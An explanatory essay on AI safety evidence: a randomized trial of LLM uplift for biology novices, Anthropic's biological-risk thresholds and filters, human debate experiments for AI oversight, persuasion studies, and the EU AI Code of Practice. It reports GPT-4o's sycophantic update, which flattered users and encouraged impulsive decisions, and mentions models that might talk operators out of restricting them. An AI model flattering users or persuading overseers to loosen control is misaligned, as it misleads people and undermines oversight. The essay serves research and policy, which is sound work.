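*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this question so far. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and they had 39 sessions of four hours each. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Apart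 from safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, participants received no instruction. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Biologists had to design tasks that resembled making a virus without training anyone to make a dangerous one. They chose a warm-up task (measuring small volumes of liquid), three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) and a final task (measuring RNA). The virus was harmless and could not copy itself, and the materials from different tasks didn't combine into anything hazardous. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol.

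The statistical design kept the researchers' hopes from influencing the result. They registered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the work began. An independent statistician handled the random assignment, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for success at virus production because the amount of material supplied had made the original one unrealistic. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

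Running the trial also required knowing how to study people. The team had to keep participants coming for eight weeks and block chatbots on the internet group's devices and network. In an exit survey, four people in that group admitted they had occasionally used AI for study help, but excluding them did not change any conclusions. The team used machine-learning knowledge to choose models that did well on biology benchmarks and to teach everyone the basics of prompting. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

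| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the main outcome, four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference in growing cells was close to the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). It met that threshold (P = 0.025) among people who had attended nearly every session, but limiting the comparison to them weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias. People with models also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

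The Frontier Model Forum, which AI labs support, partly funded the study and had a representative on its advisory board. A finding of no effect is convenient for the Forum's members. The study's registration and blinding are the main reasons to trust the result anyway.

### How many people the trial needed

Only nine people completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could therefore have changed the result.

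The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. If models double the success rate from 6% to 12%, then n = 2.80² × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.06², or about 353. A slightly more exact formula gives about 355. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. That lowers z₁ to 1.645 and n to about 280 per group, which is still more than three times the size of their groups.

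The researchers calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The confidence interval also runs up to 2.62, so the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but could not rule out a doubling.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The required number depends on the square of the gap between the rates, so detecting a gap of 6 points takes far more people than detecting one of 21.6.

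*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 other people, who also overestimated the result. Their median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 8% and 16%. The groups are small, so the differences between them could be noise. Still, the virologists' knowledge of the laboratory work did not help them predict how beginners would cope with it. A larger pilot with beginners would probably have helped the planners more than further expert opinion, and Hong and colleagues suggest something similar.

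### What the separate tasks add

Nine successes contain little information, but across all five tasks there were about 280. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model to every task at once, after seeing the results. In simplified form it is

log-odds of success = aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼxᵢ

Here aⱼ reflects how easy task j is, sᵢ is the skill of person i, xᵢ is 1 if that person has access to AI and 0 otherwise, and bⱼ is the effect of that access on task j. The model treats the five effects as related, which statisticians call partial pooling, so a clear result on one task shifts the estimates for the others.

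The skill term matters because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce a virus. If assembling DNA were unrelated to those two tasks, about 2% of the internet group (12% × 18%) should have completed all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. An analysis that treated these successes as independent would overstate the certainty of its results.

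For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI access multiplies the chance of success by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI access helps at all is 85.5%.

The estimate of 1.42 assumes that the imagined task resembles the five in the trial, and that the models' effects on measuring liquids and on assembling DNA are similar enough for one to inform estimates of the other. Nearly 80% of the successes were in measuring liquids and growing cells, so much of the evidence comes from the easiest tasks, while a real attacker would more likely fail at the hard ones. Participants also chose which tasks to spend time on. The figure is best read as a reasonable guess that the models helped somewhat.

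The 1.42 estimate is for a single task, not for making a virus. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the combined effect would be about 2.9. The statistical model's estimate for completing the core sequence is much lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both that interval and the one around 1.42 include a doubling.

### Written plans against laboratory work

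A cheaper method is to test planning on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

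Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports the company's tests of the models, combines trials of this kind with expert red-teaming. Based on this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out serious uplift and activated AI Safety Level 3. Weeks later, Opus 4 was among the models used in Active Site's laboratory study, where access to AI made no significant difference to the main outcome.

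Failing to rule out an effect is compatible with failing to detect one, but the two results push a decision in opposite directions. The methods differ enough that this will probably happen again. A rubric gives credit for each correct part, so a plan with 18 of 20 items right scores 90% even if one of the two mistakes would make it fail in the laboratory. The laboratory trial can instead understate how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the materials and a working laboratory, so the results would not include any help a model gives with obtaining them.

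Expert red-teaming has a different weakness, because specialists can discard a model's bad suggestions, which novices often can't do. But it can reveal what a model still lacks. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model tended to over-complicate experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In the planning trial for the same model, expert graders found no plan that was both credibly executable and greatly improved by the model's help.

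### Whether the result is already out of date

When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, AI labs had already released better models than the ones in the trial. No newer randomized laboratory trial with novices seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so the only substantial laboratory evidence is about models that the leading labs have since replaced.

How much this matters depends on what held the novices back. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing, better models may not change much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small for statistical significance, treats skill as one of the main barriers to making biological threats. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which also fits this explanation, because videos show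 physical technique. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that working researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the trial's own records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded at the practical work. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41%, compared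 with 21% if all 56 are counted as able to succeed.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how the others would have done with correct advice, because those who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models had often given bad advice on a step that needed no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, so the 2025 result is no reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

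A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), accepts that such studies can't keep up with model releases. Four leading models came out while this trial was running, and a team of four had spent more than a year setting it up. He proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model between trials. The cost of $1.9 million is similar to that of building a leading biology benchmark, and he thinks a shortage of people who can run trials is the bigger obstacle. His proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards later, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights.

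The benchmarks need checking. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, although the hardest ones still distinguish between models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily lab work. This research should improve the tests, but it does not involve novices.

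Trials can also become quicker. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants an older or a newer model and eight hours to work on the same task. Participants with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the final result of those with the older one. The task was speeding up a piece of AI software, whereas biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow. Comparing two models would still suit biology, since it directly measures how much has changed since the last trial. Active Site's result of 6.6% also retains some value as a baseline, because before 2025 experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work with the internet alone.

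### From evidence to safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 decision put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Under such a rule, a small trial with no significant result cannot justify removing a safeguard, because it leaves a wide range of effects possible. A trial large enough to justify removal would need hundreds of people.

In 2026 Anthropic defined two levels of danger: CB-1, where a model could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. *Section 2*, another page of third-party notes on Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic began to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, partly because the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests. Anthropic said the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited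 help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but added that this was uncertain.

The definition of CB-2 changed as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but taken literally it is a higher bar, because a model can assist a team long before it can replace the team's best scientist. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

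A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about CB-2, and novices may not be the most urgent concern. In September, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The METR author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

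The safeguards also cause problems, mostly for honest biologists. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Fable 5 model blocked by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. In September it said it had added stronger restrictions to its latest models on research that could also serve weapons (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). By November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to a different model, while vetted life-science organizations could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported about 40% fewer biology blocks than in Fable 5.1, with safeguards it considers equally robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*,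 2026). Setting these filters requires biologists who can tell vaccine research from weapons research and engineers who can build that distinction into software.

Someone also has to keep the biological weapons filters running. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months.

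## Studying the people who judge and use AI

Active Site's trial measured what people can do with AI. AI labs also use human judgement to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a model trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. If judges prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the model learns to give confident wrong answers.

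People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more thought than anyone has time for. People's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that people can judge an action's wrongness differently when the question includes the word "morally".

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. If every rating equals the true value plus a shared bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

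error = b² + σ²/n

More ratings shrink only the second term. With b = 0.5 and σ = 2, going from 16 ratings to 1,600 cuts the error from 0.5 to about 0.25, and no number of ratings would bring it below 0.25. To reduce it further, developers have to find the bias and then change the question, the judges or the procedure. Irving and Askell argued that this takes experiments on people, and that running them takes more than a background in machine learning.

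### Debate, with people playing the AI

Their main example is debate, a training method that Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The traveller can follow each argument without knowing enough to come up with it.

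A debate covers only one of very many possible lines of argument. Irving and Askell reason that a skilled debater would choose the line most likely to win, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too. All this depends on the hypothesis that the argument people find most convincing leads to a true and useful answer.

The hypothesis could easily be false. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out her bias would reach better verdicts than she could alone, but one who likes having her prejudices confirmed would train the systems to confirm them. Debate may work only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and Irving and Askell did not know whether people were above it.

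No AI system could hold such a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experimenter needs questions that she can answer but the judge can't, with false answers that sound plausible and some facts that the judge can check. In one of their informal games, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also identify the honest debater by asking both to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people invent details slowly. An AI system might invent them quickly, so a win of this kind would be poor evidence about AI debaters.

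A debate about theoretical computer science went wrong in another way. The judge, a layperson, believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions the next time. Experimental psychologists are trained to look for flaws like these before they collect data.

### What human judges did

The first larger tests were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories, and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could open the story, but some also saw quotations the writers had picked, and others saw both the quotations and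 the arguments. The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

One possible reason was that neither argument rebutted the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and a similar team added counter-arguments and gave 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

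In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about a story they could not read. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story and could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

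The judges' scores rewarded honesty about uncertainty:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she extended the debate. Before the deduction for length, a judge who puts 80% on the right answer scores −0.32, while one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6. Judges therefore did best by reporting their true beliefs and stopping once another round was unlikely to teach them much. Even so, a third of their mistakes in debates came after they stopped too early, before the debaters could respond to their final reasoning.

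Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had a newer version of GPT-4 write 16 candidates for each argument and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges, chosen from 30 after training, could not see the story either. The judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

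Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test the effect of making the AI experts more persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. If this holds for human judges too, having a second AI argue the other side becomes more valuable as AI gets better at arguing.

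### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mainly because the judges had different access to the story. Parrish's judges could look things up themselves, so an argument had little to add. In the two later experiments, the judges' only reliable evidence was the debaters' quotations, and each debater had a reason to reveal what the other left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the later experiments this way, and notes that tests in fields such as mathematics and coding found smaller gains over consultancy. This explanation also fits Parrish's finding that quotations helped but arguments didn't.

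But debaters were also more skilled and exchanges longer in the later experiments than in Parrish's, so comparing the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from hiding the story. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so participants may also have been more practised in one condition than the other.

The choice of comparison also matters, because a real assistant would seldom be wrong half of the time. Suppose judges accept a consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 34% of the time when it is wrong. In an experiment split evenly between right and wrong answers, they reach the correct answer 78% of the time. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the same judges would be correct about 88% of the time without any debate. This makes consultancy a weak baseline for everyday use. However,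 debate is meant for the tenth of cases where the assistant is wrong, and the judges would still accept about a third of those answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) takes a more realistic starting point, open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

Judges also have no opinions about a story they have never read, whereas people often have strong opinions about real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Mainstream judges switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

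*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text. In experiments with 507 people, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant judged only one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

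This is good evidence that people can learn something from a debate between AI systems without a hidden text, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The percentages imply about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, so the final gap of 9 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is also too low to train a powerful system on.

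Irving and Askell had suggested using several judges at once. If three judges are independent and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

This gives 65% when p is 0.6 but only 35% when p is 0.4, so voting improves accuracy only when judges are right more than half the time, and lowers it when they are right less often. Carro and colleagues regrouped their judges' answers into votes and found that accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Individual judges in much the same data ended at about 61%, so voting accuracy rose more partly because it started lower. Letting judges talk to each other afterwards did not help.

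AI judges would be cheaper than people, but in the same study they were an unreliable substitute. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed. It also validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

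*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes what OpenAI's staff knew before they released the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The update also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

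This is very close to what Irving and Askell warned about. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at that moment, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The user trial had the same bias, so adding more participants could not have revealed the problem.

A psychologist would have measured separately whether people liked an answer and whether it helped them. She could have randomly assigned volunteers to the old or the new model and asked them to discuss a business plan with a known flaw. She would then have checked whether they noticed the flaw, how confident they had become, and what they decided two weeks later. Suppose the update raised the share who went ahead with the bad plan from 30% to 36%. By the formula used for the biology trial, she would need about 960 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is a small study for a product with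 hundreds of millions of users.

Researchers have since run such experiments. In one cited by Bo and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends (Cheng et al., *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They still rated the flattering answers more highly, so developers can't detect this harm from thumbs-up ratings.

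OpenAI could have known about sycophancy without a psychologist, though. Machine-learning researchers had documented it by 2023, and Michael and colleagues mention it as a known risk of training on human feedback. An engineer could have written a simple test for it. OpenAI's expert testers had also sensed that something was wrong, but the company gave their impressions less weight than favourable numbers. An experiment would at least have given the people with doubts some quantitative evidence too.

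### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion is another risk that researchers can measure only by studying people. Someone could use a persuasive model for fraud or propaganda, and a misaligned model could talk its operators out of restricting it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

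A donation measures what a person does at a cost to herself. A machine-learning team might instead have asked a second model to grade how persuasive each argument sounded, which would have been much cheaper but would have measured only the second model's ratings. The human experts are just as important to the design, because without them nobody could tell whether an effect was alarming or ordinary. The result doesn't show how much influence AI has outside a study, where people can stop using it or never start.

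An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with consultants, who also argued without an opponent.

### How many social scientists the work needs

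Irving and Askell hoped to recruit from psychology, economics, political science and several other fields, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it planned to hire social scientists full time. In 2022 Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, replied with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* argues that readers had taken the title of Irving and Askell's paper too broadly. The paper described a job for someone with roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science who can run experiments on people, write code and work with machine-learning researchers. Gates guessed that employers offered "0-2 per year?" of these jobs.

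Gates fitted the description and had spent years looking for such work. OpenAI and the research organization Ought had been hiring for it in 2019, and DeepMind had one opening when Gates wrote. One applicant to DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and programming but not research on people. Gates advised most social scientists to retrain for technical research or to move into policy, operations or community building.

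Gates also published a reviewer's objection to the post, which is the best one. The reviewer argued that a count of vacancies shows what employers will pay for, and that the field might need a hundred social scientists whom nobody has funded. Commenters also disagreed about the number. One thought the field could absorb more than 5,000 over 30 years. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, called the sociologists on those teams "massively useful" and said the hard part was finding the openings.

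In a study published in August 2026 that bears on this objection, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline valued studies of people more than their current practice reflected. When they rated what held them back on a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether such studies were useful or robust only 1.2. One interviewee had a complete proposal for a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI, but lost the grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some students said their supervisors had discouraged research with people.

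So Gates may have been right about the jobs but wrong to infer much from them about the need. But the survey can't settle how large the need is. Most of its respondents came through one conference and the researchers' own contacts, and those who agreed to an interview probably already favoured human studies. Respondents could also say that more of this research would be valuable without giving anything up, whereas a lab that hires a psychologist may have to hire one fewer engineer. Technical researchers preferred human methods less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did, which matters if they make most of the hiring decisions.

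The interviews support Gates on the level of skill required. One policy researcher called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look well founded. The debate experiments were much better, but their weaknesses were also in experimental design, such as an unrealistic comparison and, in one study, conditions that began months apart.

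Gates's job description fits those experiments well but is too narrow for the GPT-4o case, which required fairly ordinary experimental psychology and no knowledge of how to train a model. A psychologist would have needed access to the update before its release, and someone at OpenAI willing to delay the launch because of her findings.

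## Writing safety duties into law

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but nothing obliged the company to act on those doubts. A legal duty can change that, but someone first has to turn an aim such as preventing catastrophes into requirements that a company can follow and a regulator can check. The European Union has probably gone furthest with this in its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI models (such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) began to apply in August 2025.

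Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their makers must assess and reduce such risks, test the models, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", in the words of the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). An engineer can't tell from this wording which protections are adequate. The Act therefore required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, to arrange for a code of practice with the details.

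### Who wrote the European code

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code, with input from more than 1,000 AI companies, academics, copyright holders, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office appointed the experts to lead four working groups, three of which produced the chapter on safety and security. The chairs of those three were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning; Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

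Drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, as the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act and may face closer scrutiny, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns clients. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

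### Assessing severe risks

Lawyers had to decide who this duty covers. The Act presumes systemic risk when a company has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. This threshold is easy to apply but quickly becomes outdated. In an opening statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote the text for only 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update it or let companies contest it quickly. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a two-year grace period.

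A company that signs must write a framework for managing risk. The framework sets out levels of risk, the safeguards each level would require, and an estimate of when one of the company's models will reach the next level. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Between these assessments, it runs lighter tests at set points, for example after a certain amount of training.

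The Code doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria, justifies them and reports the results to the AI Office. The evidence therefore comes largely from the company's own documents, and its quality depends on what engineers and scientists can measure.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that have to write such a document, follows the Code in setting standards for tests. A test should have internal validity (the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility, and it should leave a safety margin. Active Site's biology trial shows how hard this is, because it could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. A company that had set its threshold there would have had to decide what to do without proof that its models were below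 it. The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for such cases, but the principle doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be.

Some of the evidence has to come from the people a model affects. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* mentions interviews, surveys and community consultation among the ways to gather it. These methods raise the same problems of experimental design that weakened the debate studies.

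Even the Code's organizational parts need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a company to specify who is responsible for managing risk. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* analysed how companies should read it. The analysis uses standard legal methods, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. Such rules can matter in practice. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI decided that a test could continue after an alarm. A rule about who is responsible for such a decision might have sent it to someone with more authority, or at least made it clear who was accountable for it.

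### Securing a model against named attackers

During drafting, the Code's security duty changed from a fixed level to a goal that each company sets for itself. The company must name the attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. METR's template changed in the same way. One version called for security that meets at least RAND's Level 3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. In August 2025, after the final Code, METR instead asked for robust protections designed against "threat actors".

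The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would gain little from stealing it. It also ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The exemption makes legal sense, but engineers have to decide what "less capable" means, for example when a model is worse than a public one at writing software but better at biology.

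Evidence about security is also uneven. An inspector can verify that two people approve each request for the weights. Whether the whole system would stop a crime syndicate is a prediction, and a company usually supports it by hiring people to attack the system. Suppose there is an even chance that a usable way in exists, and that the hired team would find it 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a way in exists is

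0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

That is better than 50%, but a company could not reasonably call it proof. The calculation also depends on the team's success rate, which nobody knows for attackers that have rarely been caught.

The Act requires adequate protection, so a theft doesn't by itself prove that a company broke the law, and a company with inadequate protection is in breach even if nothing is stolen. Reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing either. If it were, companies would have a reason not to report. The Commission can fine a company in breach up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

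Naming the attackers gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge. For example, Anthropic's 2025 security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders". A regulator could ask how that exclusion fits a duty to protect against insiders, and would then need an engineer to judge the answer.

### Checking how much computation a company used

Some of these difficulties are technical, and research could reduce them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) defines "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. Researchers in this field can identify where rules are needed, estimate how well a proposed rule would work, and design ways to enforce it. Anka Reuel was also a vice-chair in the group that wrote the Code's governance measures.

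One of their open problems is how to verify what a company has used its computers for. The European threshold depends on it, and Illinois has a similar one at 10^26 operations. The computation available for a training run is

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × utilization × seconds

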